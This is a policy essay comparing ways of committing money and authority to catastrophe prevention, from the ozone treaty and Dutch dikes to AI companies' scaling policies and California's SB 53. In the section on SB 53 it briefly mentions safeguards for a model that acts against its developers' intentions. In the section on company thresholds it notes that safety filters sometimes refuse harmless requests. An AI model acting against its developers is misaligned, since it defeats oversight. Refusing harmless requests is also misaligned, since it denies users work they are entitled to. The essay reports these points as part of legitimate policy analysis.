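Counts of laws show that legislators' attention to AI was rising before the break-in. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that in 2024, US states passed 131 AI-related laws, up from 49 in 2023, and mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose by 21%. But such counts include laws on subjects like deepfakes, so they are weak evidence of attention to catastrophic risk. Counting hearings and bills on loss of control or engineered pandemics separately would be a better measure.

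Spending is harder to track, because governments rarely report AI safety as a separate item. Among early commitments, Britain announced £100 million in April 2023 for a team that later became its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. For fiscal 2024, the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American equivalent, about a twenty-fourth of what HHS awarded that year through the hospital preparedness program. Both governments fell far short of the 1% of output or more that most of Jones's simulations recommended, even allowing for safety research that companies and other agencies fund. Skeptics who put the risk much lower than Jones does could still defend the small budgets.

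### Competition, lobbying and expertise

Competition could explain why governments weaken safety rules even when they take the danger seriously. Trump replaced Biden's order with one about removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and the European Commission presented its delays as part of a plan to make European business more competitive. Talks with China fit this explanation too, because a country that fears falling behind has more reason to accept limits if they also bind its rival. Among companies, competition may limit restraint without preventing it altogether. OpenAI paused unilaterally, but only for days or weeks at a time, and the first pause covered only some of its training.

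The evidence for lobbying as an explanation comes mainly from California. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and the law that replaced it, which Anthropic supported, dropped the provisions that would have cost developers most, such as the shutdown requirement. This matches the prediction that companies will have most influence over technical details. But the legislature had passed the stronger bill despite the companies' opposition, and Governor Newsom gave reasons for his veto that people without a commercial interest also accepted. The public record cannot show how much the companies' objections influenced him.

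Newsom also asked a group of academics to advise on AI rules after the veto, and legislators drew on their work when they wrote SB 53. Lack of expertise seems to have delayed the law and changed its content. It may have done the same in Europe, where regulators said that technical standards were not ready. But officials did not lack expertise before Covid-19. They had rehearsed a similar pandemic, calculated that they would need more than $10 billion at once, and identified the shortage of masks. Competition with other countries and industry opposition also gave them no obvious reason to leave American hospitals unprepared.

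The three factors therefore seem to add to a neglect of prevention that exists without them. They explain particular decisions about AI, such as the veto and the delays, better than they explain why governments spend so little before a disaster. Researchers could separate their effects from the general neglect by comparing AI safety measures that no company opposes and that give rivals no advantage, such as money for government testing, with measures that restrict development. If governments neglected both equally, competition and lobbying could not be the main cause.

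## Designs that commit money and authority in advance

A government that takes a distant danger seriously can't count on its successors to do the same. It can try to bind them with a commitment device, such as a protected fund or an independent agency. Countries have used such devices against ozone loss, floods, asteroids and inflation, and AI companies have tried something similar by publishing promises about their own conduct. Some of these arrangements have lasted for decades, while others failed the first time someone in charge wanted to end them.

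### The ozone treaty

In the 1970s the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina theorized that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could reach the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries only to research, cooperation and unspecified "appropriate" measures. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required rich countries to cut the main CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1999.

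The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing the main controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They could exempt a non-member that submitted data showing it was obeying the limits.

Such penalties can make it worthwhile for a country to contribute to a public good. In the earlier example, a program costs 6 and is worth 5 to each of two countries. A country gains 5 if it stays out while the other pays, and 2 if both join and share the cost. If losing trade costs an outsider more than 3, joining becomes the better choice, but only if the other country has joined, since a country that joins alone still loses 1. The treaty dealt with this by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

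Poorer countries had done little to cause ozone depletion and had more urgent concerns, but their use of CFCs would probably have grown as they became richer. The Montreal Protocol gave them more time to comply, and in 1990 its members added a fund to help pay for the switch to other chemicals. DeSombre (2000) reports in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that the 14-country committee running the fund rejected every work program the implementing agencies submitted to its third meeting, which pushed the agencies to coordinate.

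The Montreal Protocol lets members speed up cuts to the chemicals it already lists without every country's consent. Two-thirds of members can vote for faster cuts, provided that they include a majority of rich countries and a majority of poor ones. Six months after formal notice, the new schedule binds all members, including those that voted against it. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Expert panels advise members on the science and on which substitutes are practical. Members voted to replace a planned 50% cut in CFCs by 1999 with a complete phaseout in rich countries by 1996. A government that wanted to slow the cuts had to win over a large majority, whereas under most treaties it could decline to ratify the change.

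The Protocol has halted 99% of world production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). WMO, the UN's weather agency, reports that the UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if current policies continue, the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

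The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of how well the treaty works. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was one of the smallest in recent decades, with a peak shortfall of 36.7 million tons of ozone, more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, because unusually strong winds around the Antarctic trapped more cold air. NOAA (2026) quotes a scientist's estimate that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. Such estimates let scientists show the public what prevention achieved even in a bad year, which few levee builders can do.

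### How much credit the treaty deserves

Countries might have cut CFCs without a treaty. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, argue that the cuts of the late 1980s fit a model in which each country acts only in its own interest, and that national income and two measures of countries' preferences explain most of the variation. But Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that this research relied largely on estimated emissions, which overstated the cuts compared with the figures countries reported to the UN. The simple relationship between income and cuts disappeared in the reported figures. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, rejected free riding as a motive for not ratifying. Neither result shows how much difference the treaty made. The early cuts are also a poor test of the treaty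 because its trade bans, fund and faster schedules mostly came later.

The ozone case was easier than most, though in 1987 the evidence of harm and the substitutes for CFCs were less advanced than people often say. Scientists had reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits that discovery with spurring countries to adopt controls. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) reports that the loss was far worse than scientists had forecast. But DeSombre points out that by 1987 nobody had measured any damage to people or nature, or had clear evidence that CFCs had caused the loss. Companies had studied substitutes, but none was an obvious replacement and any would probably be expensive. The evidence and the substitutes improved over the next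 few years, while members were voting for faster cuts.

Industry also had reasons to cooperate. American producers expected strict rules at home and preferred rules that also bound their foreign competitors. Those developing substitutes stood to gain customers abroad. AI companies might also prefer uniform limits to limits on themselves alone. But refrigerators work about as well with a different coolant, while removing an AI system's dangerous abilities would often remove the ones its customers want.

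The treaty's main weakness is its exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials (feedstocks) for other products. Members allowed it because they assumed that only 0.5% of these chemicals would leak and that production would fall. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put typical leakage at 3.6% in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. Reported feedstock use rose 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Together, these figures imply emissions about 19 times what they would be with 0.5% leakage and use at its 2000 level. Reimann and colleagues expect that, without new measures, ozone recovery outside the polar regions will be delayed by 7 years (range 6 to 11).

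Treaty members also depend on monitoring to catch cheating. Scientists found an unexplained rise of about 13,000 tons a year in emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical. The effect on ozone has been small, but continued emissions of 67,000 tons a year would delay Antarctic recovery by well over a decade, according to *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*. The monitoring network is now shrinking, and WMO warns that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). A treaty can remain legally binding even if its members stop paying for the instruments needed to check compliance.

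### Dutch flood protection

A storm surge in February 1953 killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. The government appointed a committee to decide how strong the country's sea defenses should be. The mathematician David van Dantzig treated this as a cost-benefit problem. Each extra meter of dike costs money but makes a flood less likely, so the country should build until the next bit of height costs more than the damage it prevents.

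Suppose a dike has a 1-in-200 chance of failing each year, a flood would cost €20 billion, and the discount rate is 2%. The present value of the expected damage over all future years is 0.005 × €20 billion / 0.02, or €5 billion. If each extra meter costs €100 million and makes failure ten times less likely, the first meter prevents €4.5 billion of expected damage, the second €450 million, and the third only €45 million. The country should therefore add about two meters, which lowers the yearly chance of failure to 1 in 20,000. These numbers are invented, but real Dutch standards are similarly strict. The committee recommended that defenses along the most populated part of the coast withstand a storm surge expected once in 10,000 years.

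A 1996 Dutch law made flood-protection standards binding and required regular inspections. Parliament revised the standards, with effect from 2017, so that by 2050 nobody living behind the main dikes should face more than a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of dying in a flood. The law helps keep attention on a risk that most residents never experience. When an inspection finds a dike too weak, officials have to explain a breach of a legal standard, even if voters aren't thinking about floods. A national inspection in 2011 found that about a third of the main defenses fell short.

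The Dutch Delta Act of 2012 created the Delta Fund, which sets aside more than €1 billion a year for flood protection and fresh water and has a budget that extends more than a decade ahead. The act also created a commissioner, who prepares a program every year that the government sends to parliament with the national budget. Jacobs and Matthews's experiments suggest that a separate fund may also make people more willing to pay.

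Parliament passed the Delta Act without a new Dutch catastrophe to prompt it. A government committee had recommended the program in 2008, mainly because of rising seas and changing rivers. But the Dutch still remembered the 1953 flood, high rivers had forced about 250,000 people to evacuate in 1995, and Hurricane Katrina had recently shown what happens when levees fail in a rich country. The Delta Act is therefore good evidence that a society can act on a forecast about a familiar danger, but weaker evidence that it can do so for a danger no one has seen.

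The country's geography may explain much of the rest. About a quarter of the Netherlands is below sea level, so flood protection benefits a large share of voters, and a flood would damage the whole economy. The Dutch also have regional water authorities, some older than the national government, with elected boards and their own taxes. A country without these advantages could copy the fund and the commissioner but get less from them.

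The Netherlands has not had a flood like that of 1953 since, although such floods are rare enough that luck could be part of the reason. Parliament can still cut the fund or postpone a deadline with an ordinary vote, and the commissioner can advise the government but cannot force it to spend. Reinforcing the dikes has proved slow and expensive, and commissioners have warned that the planned money will not cover all the work. When rivers and streams flooded the southern province of Limburg in July 2021, much of the damage was along smaller waterways that the national standards do not cover. The ozone treaty's exemption for raw materials left a similar gap.

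### The search for asteroids

In the 1990s Congress pressed NASA, the US space agency, to look for asteroids that might hit the Earth. In 1998 NASA set a goal of finding, within ten years, 90% of those at least a kilometer wide, which could cause a global catastrophe. It reached the goal two or three years late, and surveys have now found about 95% of them. None of those known poses a significant threat over the next century.

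Congress then set a harder target in 2005, requiring NASA by law to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters wide by the end of 2020. Objects that size could devastate a region. NASA had found about 40% of them by the deadline, and the share was still a little under half in 2025.

The difference was mostly money. Congress set the 2005 target in law without funding the telescopes scientists said they would need. The yearly budget for finding near-Earth objects was about $4 million in 2009 and reached about $20 million by 2012, partly because the Obama administration planned to send astronauts to an asteroid. It then doubled by 2014, after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 and injured about 1,500 people. In 2022 NASA committed to launching a $1.2 billion space telescope, designed for the search, by 2028.

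A missed target can still be useful. The gap between 40% and 90% was easy to see, and scientists used it for years to argue for the space telescope. A law that asked NASA to "give due attention" to asteroids would not have given them such a clear shortfall to cite.

The asteroid program also has thresholds for action that do not depend on public alarm. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, issues a warning when an object larger than about 10 meters has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. A second group starts considering deflection missions when an object is larger than about 50 meters and has more than a 1% chance of impact within 50 years.

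Asteroid 2024 YR4 tested both rules in 2025. A telescope in Chile had discovered it in December 2024. Astronomers thought it was 40 to 90 meters wide, large enough to destroy a city, and might hit the Earth on December 22, 2032. The network issued its warning on January 29, when the chance of impact passed 1%. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on February 18 and fell to 0.004% within a week.

The rise and sudden fall were not a sign of confusion. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will be somewhere on a line 1.27 million kilometers long when it reaches the Earth's orbit, and that the Earth is on that line. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometers wide, so it covers 1% of the line. If better observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometers and the Earth is still on it, the chance of impact rises to 3.1%. The odds often rise this way before a miss, then drop almost to zero once the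 line is short enough to exclude the Earth.

Because they had an agreed threshold, officials published the numbers as they changed, and astronomers got time on the largest telescopes, including the James Webb Space Telescope. Without the threshold, officials would have had to decide during those weeks whether a 1% chance of losing a city in 2032 was worth announcing, with some risk of looking foolish afterwards.

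Asteroid protection probably succeeded for other reasons as well. It costs little, nobody profits from asteroids, and physicists agree on how to calculate an orbit. Two Hollywood films about an impact came out in 1998, the year NASA adopted its first goal, and four years earlier astronomers had watched a comet hit Jupiter. Experts on AI disagree about the probability of a catastrophe by a factor of a hundred or more, so a rule that applies when the chance exceeds 1% would only shift the argument to whether it does. AI companies have instead tied their thresholds to model capabilities, which they can test.

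### Central banks and the temptation to wait

Independent central banks are the best-studied example of politicians giving up power to protect themselves from their own short-term interests. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why a government that dislikes inflation may still cause it. Unexpected inflation briefly raises employment, so a government gains by surprising people, but people learn to expect the inflation.

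In a simplified example, a government's payoff is 4 × (inflation − expected inflation) − inflation². If people expect zero inflation, a government that sets 2% gets 8 − 4 = 4, which is better than the 0 it would get by keeping prices stable. People therefore come to expect 2%, and without the surprise the payoff falls to −4. The government can get back to 0 by handing the decision to a central bank that is not tempted to create surprise inflation. Promising stable prices would not work, because everyone knows the government would be tempted to break the promise.

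Voters in Gailmard and Patty's levee model have the same trouble making a credible promise. Long terms in office, limits on dismissal, and a ban on government instructions about interest rates usually protect independent central banks.

Early evidence that independent central banks keep inflation low looked strong. In a 1993 article, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, with the most independent central banks, had average inflation of about 3% a year, while Italy, New Zealand and Spain, with some of the least independent, averaged between 7% and 9%. Independence did not seem to reduce economic growth.

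Later economists questioned whether central bank independence caused low inflation. Adam Posen argued that countries with powerful financial industries, which lose from inflation, tend to get both low inflation and independent central banks. After the hyperinflation of the 1920s, Germans might have kept inflation low under any arrangement. In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron compared a larger set of countries and found that independence explained little of the difference in inflation once they accounted for factors such as openness to trade and past inflation. Inflation also fell in most of the world during the 1990s, including in some countries that had not reformed their central banks.

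A central bank's legal independence can be a misleading guide to its independence in practice. Alex Cukierman and colleagues found in the early 1990s that legal independence went with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. There, how often governments replaced the head of the central bank was a better guide. More recently, Turkey's President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who opposed high interest rates, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, and official inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Energy prices and a falling currency contributed, but most other countries faced the same energy prices and had far lower inflation.

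Independence faces similar pressure even where the law protects it better. In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which Cook denied. Trump had spent months demanding lower interest rates. The courts allowed Cook to stay in office while the case continued. The legal protection mattered, because Trump could have removed her in a day if she had served on a White House policy council.

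Statistics offices publish inflation every month, so the public can see within a year or two whether a central bank is doing its job. An agency that prevented an AI catastrophe would have no comparable figure to publish, so politicians could more easily attack it for the costs it imposed.

### A prevention fund that did not last

The United States has tried to protect disaster prevention from the budget cycle by tying its funding to relief spending. In 2018 Congress allowed the government to set aside for prevention an amount equal to up to 6% of what it expected to spend on certain kinds of help after major disasters, so prevention funding could grow as relief did. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used this money for the Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) program, which gave grants for projects such as flood walls, stronger power lines and storm shelters.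 BRIC offered $500 million in its first round and about $2.3 billion in its third. The 2021 infrastructure law added $1 billion over five years.

In April 2025 FEMA announced that it was ending BRIC, calling it wasteful and political, and canceled the applications from earlier years. The government did not offer a replacement at the time. Communities had waited years for money from BRIC, and those that could afford specialists to write applications had an advantage, but these were reasons to simplify the program rather than end it.

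The formula turned out to be a weak commitment. Under the law, the president "may" set aside the money, which left the amount to the administration. BRIC's grants were also competitive, so few communities had an interest in the program beyond their own project. The program had existed for less than five years and many of its projects were still unbuilt, so most people who would have benefited had never heard of it.

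The program nevertheless survived in court. A group of mostly Democratic-led states sued in July 2025. In August, federal judge Richard Stearns in Massachusetts barred FEMA from spending about $4 billion of BRIC's money on anything else, and in December he ruled that ending the program was unlawful. Congress had written prevention grants into law, so the agency could not abolish them by announcement. But communities had already lost months, and projects with expiring permits or local matching funds are hard to restart.

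On February 28, 2001, the George W. Bush administration released a budget that proposed ending Project Impact, a disaster prevention program from the 1990s. The same day, a magnitude 6.8 earthquake struck near Seattle, one of the program's first communities. The program still ended. It had no funding formula, and no states sued. The American record suggests that, besides a good return on each dollar, a prevention program needs mandatory funding and people who would notice if it ended.

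### Thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

Several AI companies have published rules that resemble the asteroid network's. Each company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises to add safeguards or stop if a model has it. Anthropic published the first major version in September 2023. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that could substantially help someone with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons would need much stronger protection against theft and misuse. If Anthropic couldn't provide this protection, it would pause training more powerful models. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

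At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies jointly promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Like the Delta Act, these promises were made before the disaster they were meant to prevent. But unlike the Act, they left each company free to change its own promise, judge whether it had kept it, and decide what would happen if it had not.

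The table lists important steps between February 2025 and February 2026.

| Company | Thresholds it applied | Thresholds or promises it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold | Narrowed its security standard days earlier; dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026 |
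| OpenAI | Treated ChatGPT agent as "High" risk for biology in July 2025 and added safeguards | Removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025 and allowed itself to respond to rivals' weaker safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025 after tests suggested it might be near a weapons threshold | Added thresholds for harmful manipulation in September 2025 |
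| xAI | – | Published a draft in February 2025, missed its own May deadline, and issued a final version in August |

The thresholds led Anthropic and OpenAI to act before they had proof that a model was dangerous, which is what a precautionary rule should achieve. The safeguards, such as filters that block detailed questions about pathogens, cost money and sometimes refuse harmless requests. But no threshold kept a company from releasing a model in these cases, and the companies might have added many of the same filters without a framework, to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. The frameworks work best for identifying when a company must do something it can already do.

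The promise to stop was harder to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Its new policy separated the measures it would take regardless of what others did from those it thought the whole industry should take, and promised regular reports on the risks of its models. OpenAI's 2025 framework let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI said so publicly and judged that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

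These changes fit the model in which each country or company gains from restraint only if its rivals hold back too. Anthropic's argument may well be right, but it applies to nearly every situation in which keeping the promise would have required a sacrifice. A threshold that a company can drop when rivals are close behind gives little protection during a race. The ozone treaty solved this problem by penalizing countries that did not join, but a single company cannot penalize its rivals this way. OpenAI stopped some training twice in 2026, but in response to incidents rather than a capability threshold.

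### Turning company promises into law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety plans they publish. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue, and far less for the largest companies.

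The first public dispute came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without protections that its own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cyberattacks, and the group said that this called for safeguards in case the model itself acted against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that its wording had been unclear. The company had at least written a specific sentence that critics could quote and a court could interpret, whereas vague promises would have given the group no basis for its allegation.

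SB 53 lets a developer weaken its plan, but if the change is significant, the developer must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause without breaking the law. The law may also discourage ambitious promises, since a company that promises more takes on more legal risk.

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their own frameworks contain. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply, including by defining levels of risk they will not accept. OpenAI,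 Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Unlike Dutch flood standards, the state laws are vulnerable to federal intervention. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers unconstitutional or in conflict with federal policy. Congress could also override them. A company deciding how much to invest in meeting California's rules therefore has to consider how long those rules will last. A town faces a similar problem when deciding whether to spend its own money on a flood wall that depends on a BRIC grant.

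## Designs that assess risks or speak for future generations

Some public bodies can inform or advise a government but cannot make it act. They include scientific panels that assess a danger and officials who speak for people too young to vote or not yet born. Since they commit no money in advance, their influence depends on persuasion, publicity and any legal duty on governments to answer them.

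### Climate science that governments approve

Two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Every five to seven years, hundreds of volunteer scientists review the published evidence and write reports that run to thousands of pages. The IPCC does no research of its own. Government delegates go through each report's short summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects, but the scientists can reject any change that contradicts the full report.

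Governments find it hard to dispute a summary that their own delegates accepted, but delegates can also remove what they dislike. At a meeting in Berlin in 2014, they cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, partly because some governments feared that others would use the figures against them in treaty talks. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

Britain's net-zero law is a clear example of a decision that followed from an IPCC report. In October 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting global warming to 1.5°C would require net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050. A week later the British government asked its official adviser, the Climate Change Committee, whether to tighten the national target. The committee recommended net zero by 2050 in May 2019, and Parliament made it law in June. A 2008 act had created the committee and required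 ministers to answer its yearly progress reports, an arrangement few countries had. At UN talks in December 2018, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the IPCC's report.

Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990, when the IPCC published its first assessment. Emissions might have risen further without the IPCC, but nobody can measure by how much. The ozone treaty's expert panels had a more direct route to policy, because they advised members who could vote for faster cuts.

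### A register that listed pandemics

National risk registers assess many dangers at once, so that officials can compare them. Britain has published one since 2008. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a confidential assessment.

For each risk, the responsible department describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of the event. Guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) tells departments to base the scenario on evidence such as intelligence reports, data and historical precedent. Using a severe case for every risk prevents officials from comparing the worst version of one with the best version of another.

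Officials then score each scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the likelihood score covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and the next two for deliberate attacks. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, and the higher scores cover 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and more than 25%. The impact score reflects the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. A pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Its 5–25% chance over five years equals a yearly chance of about 1% to 5.6%.

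This method is poorly suited to extinction. Jones's baseline 1% risk from AI over ten years would be about 0.5% over five, which scores 2 for likelihood. The impact would score 5, the maximum, but so does a nationwide power outage. Extinction might not be scored at all, because the reasonable worst case leaves out highly unlikely extremes and relies partly on precedent.

The British government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, like climate change and antibiotic resistance, and assesses it separately from sudden emergencies. Departments must still show how AI could make emergencies worse, for example by speeding up cyberattacks. This approach suits gradual harms better than a sudden loss of control.

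Covid-19 showed that a high score on a risk register can lead to little preparation. The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2* (2015) covered human diseases, and pandemic flu had been among the top risks since the first register. In 2016 the government rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and found that its plans were inadequate. By June 2020 officials had completed only 8 of the exercise's 22 recommendations, and they had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The high score came with no funding, and no law required ministers to explain why a known weakness remained.

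The register's 2017 edition also underestimated the danger, putting the possible deaths in Britain from a new infectious disease other than flu at up to 100. The Covid-19 inquiry concluded in 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. So even if ministers had acted on every risk score in the register, they would have been only partly ready.

### Wales's law for future generations

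In Wales, the Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 requires public bodies to consider long-term needs and how to prevent problems, and to set objectives that contribute to seven national goals, such as "a resilient Wales". Stokes and Smyth (2024), in *Hope-Bearing Legislation?*, count 48 bodies with these duties, including the Welsh ministers and all 22 local councils.

A commissioner advises these bodies and can formally review how well one of them is protecting future generations. The body must reply to the commissioner's recommendations but need not follow them. *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review by the Welsh parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee, found that only the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had used this power, and only twice. Howe told the committee that the threat of a review had sometimes led to action. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, said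 it was unclear whether the reviews themselves had changed anything.

Reviews are expensive, and Welsh ministers, whom the commissioner may review, set the commissioner's budget. The office gets about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. New accounting rules also prevent it from saving up money for a review.

The committee found good practice in places but little change across the system. Wales's auditor general had similarly reported in 2025 that the Act influenced planning and daily decisions but that some bodies gave it little or no explicit consideration. Several witnesses, including Howe, said it was hard to prove that the Act had caused any particular decision.

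The cancellation of a motorway near Newport illustrates this difficulty. Howe had argued that the road conflicted with the Act, and the Welsh Government called the suggestion "wholly unwarranted" (Clark, 2018, *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*). A planning inspector recommended the road after an inquiry that sat for 83 days, but First Minister Mark Drakeford refused to build it in June 2019. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2019) welcomed the "brave decision".

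Drakeford's official decision letter, *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor Around Newport* (2019), gives two reasons for refusing the road: the government would not fund it, and the damage to protected wetlands outweighed the benefits. The letter mentions the Well-being of Future Generations Act by name only to say that refusing the road would not breach it. The Act may have influenced the decision indirectly, since the letter lists the government's well-being objectives, which the Act requires, among the things Drakeford considered. But he might well have made the same decision without the Act. *Black route blocked* (Senedd Research, 2019) points out that the government had declared a climate emergency only weeks earlier. The estimated cost had also risen above £1.3 billion, after a previous first minister had said it would be nowhere near £1 billion.

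Attempts to enforce the Act in court have failed. In March 2019 campaigners challenged a council's decision to close Cymer Afan Comprehensive School. The court refused them a full hearing, according to 11KBW (2019), the chambers of the council's barristers. Mrs Justice Lambert called the Act's duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational", quoted in BBC News' *Law to protect future generations in Wales 'useless'*. She also found that the closure was consistent with the council's published objectives, so the campaigners would probably have lost even if the Act had let them sue. Howe decided not to intervene, partly because the office had limited resources.

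Stokes and Smyth report that three High Court judges, in two cases, have taken the view that nobody can enforce the Act through judicial review, the process by which courts decide whether public bodies have acted lawfully. Stokes and Smyth think this is too sweeping. A judge could easily check whether a council had published its objectives or considered long-term needs. But once a council shows that it considered those needs, judges will rarely question how much weight it gave them. Enforcing these duties might therefore improve public bodies' paperwork more than their decisions.

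The Senedd committee recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner bring legal challenges, and that the Senedd itself appoint and fund the commissioner. The government had already rejected a proposal to set aside money for prevention, arguing that public bodies should control their own budgets.

### Hungary's commissioner

Hungary gave its representative of future generations much stronger powers. Parliament created the post in December 2007 with almost no opposition, and in May 2008 it elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as the first commissioner. Fülöp could inspect premises and documents without a court's permission. He could seek to have an official decision suspended if it appeared illegal and threatened irreversible environmental damage. He could also appeal against environmental permits and ask the Constitutional Court to review laws. Everyone the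 office investigated had to answer its findings by a deadline. The office had 35 staff, and parliament set its budget.

*The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* (Tóth Ambrusné, 2010) reports that the commissioner's office received 422 complaints between mid-2008 and the end of 2009. It opened 271 investigations, completed 97 and found wrongdoing in 26 cases. Some decisions changed as a result. A district of Budapest held back a plan for denser housing near a polluted motorway and ordered an impact assessment instead. The city of Miskolc revised its smog plan, and members of parliament proposed forestry bill amendments that matched the commissioner's objections.

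In other cases the commissioner failed. A court sided with the authorities that had approved a power plant near a World Heritage wine region, and Fülöp's criticisms had no effect on the 2010 state budget. Tóth Ambrusné worked for the office and would be expected to present it favorably, but the examples are specific and include these defeats. Most of the successes concerned local plans, where a warning about the law could be enough. The budget involved far more money and many more interests, and the commissioner could only give an opinion on it.

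Strong legal protection did not preserve the office. Only a two-thirds majority of parliament could dismiss the commissioner, but Viktor Orbán's party and its ally won more than two-thirds of the seats in April 2010 and passed a new constitution in 2011. AJBH's *The Role of the Ombudsman* explains that a merger then turned the specialist commissioners into deputies of a single ombudsman.

In the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Interview with new trustee Dr. Sándor Fülöp* (2016), Fülöp recalled an attempt to abolish the office. Support from hundreds of civic groups, religious organizations and some politicians saved a deputy's post. An international body then downgraded the general ombudsman's office in 2022 after finding that it lacked independence, according to *Persisting Failure to Step Up for Human Rights* (2025), a paper by the Hungarian civil liberties group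 TASZ.

Israel's commission for future generations, created in 2001, lasted one parliamentary term. Witnesses told the Senedd committee that the commission was abolished because of its considerable powers, which included the ability to delay bills. Hungary is weaker evidence that strong powers provoke abolition, because the merger also ended the independence of the commissioner for ethnic minorities, who had weaker powers than Fülöp.

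### Finland's committee and imaginary descendants

Finland's parliament has a Committee for the Future, which began in 1993 as a temporary body and became permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are members of parliament from all the main parties. The government submits a report on the country's long-term future once each parliamentary term, and the committee prepares parliament's response. It also studies new technologies and commissions research, but it rarely handles legislation.

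The political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio studied the committee in 2020 and found that it let members discuss distant problems without much party conflict, but had limited influence on laws. The two findings are probably connected, since parties have less reason to fight over a committee with little power. The committee's long life therefore shows that a parliament will tolerate such a body, but is little evidence that it changes policy.

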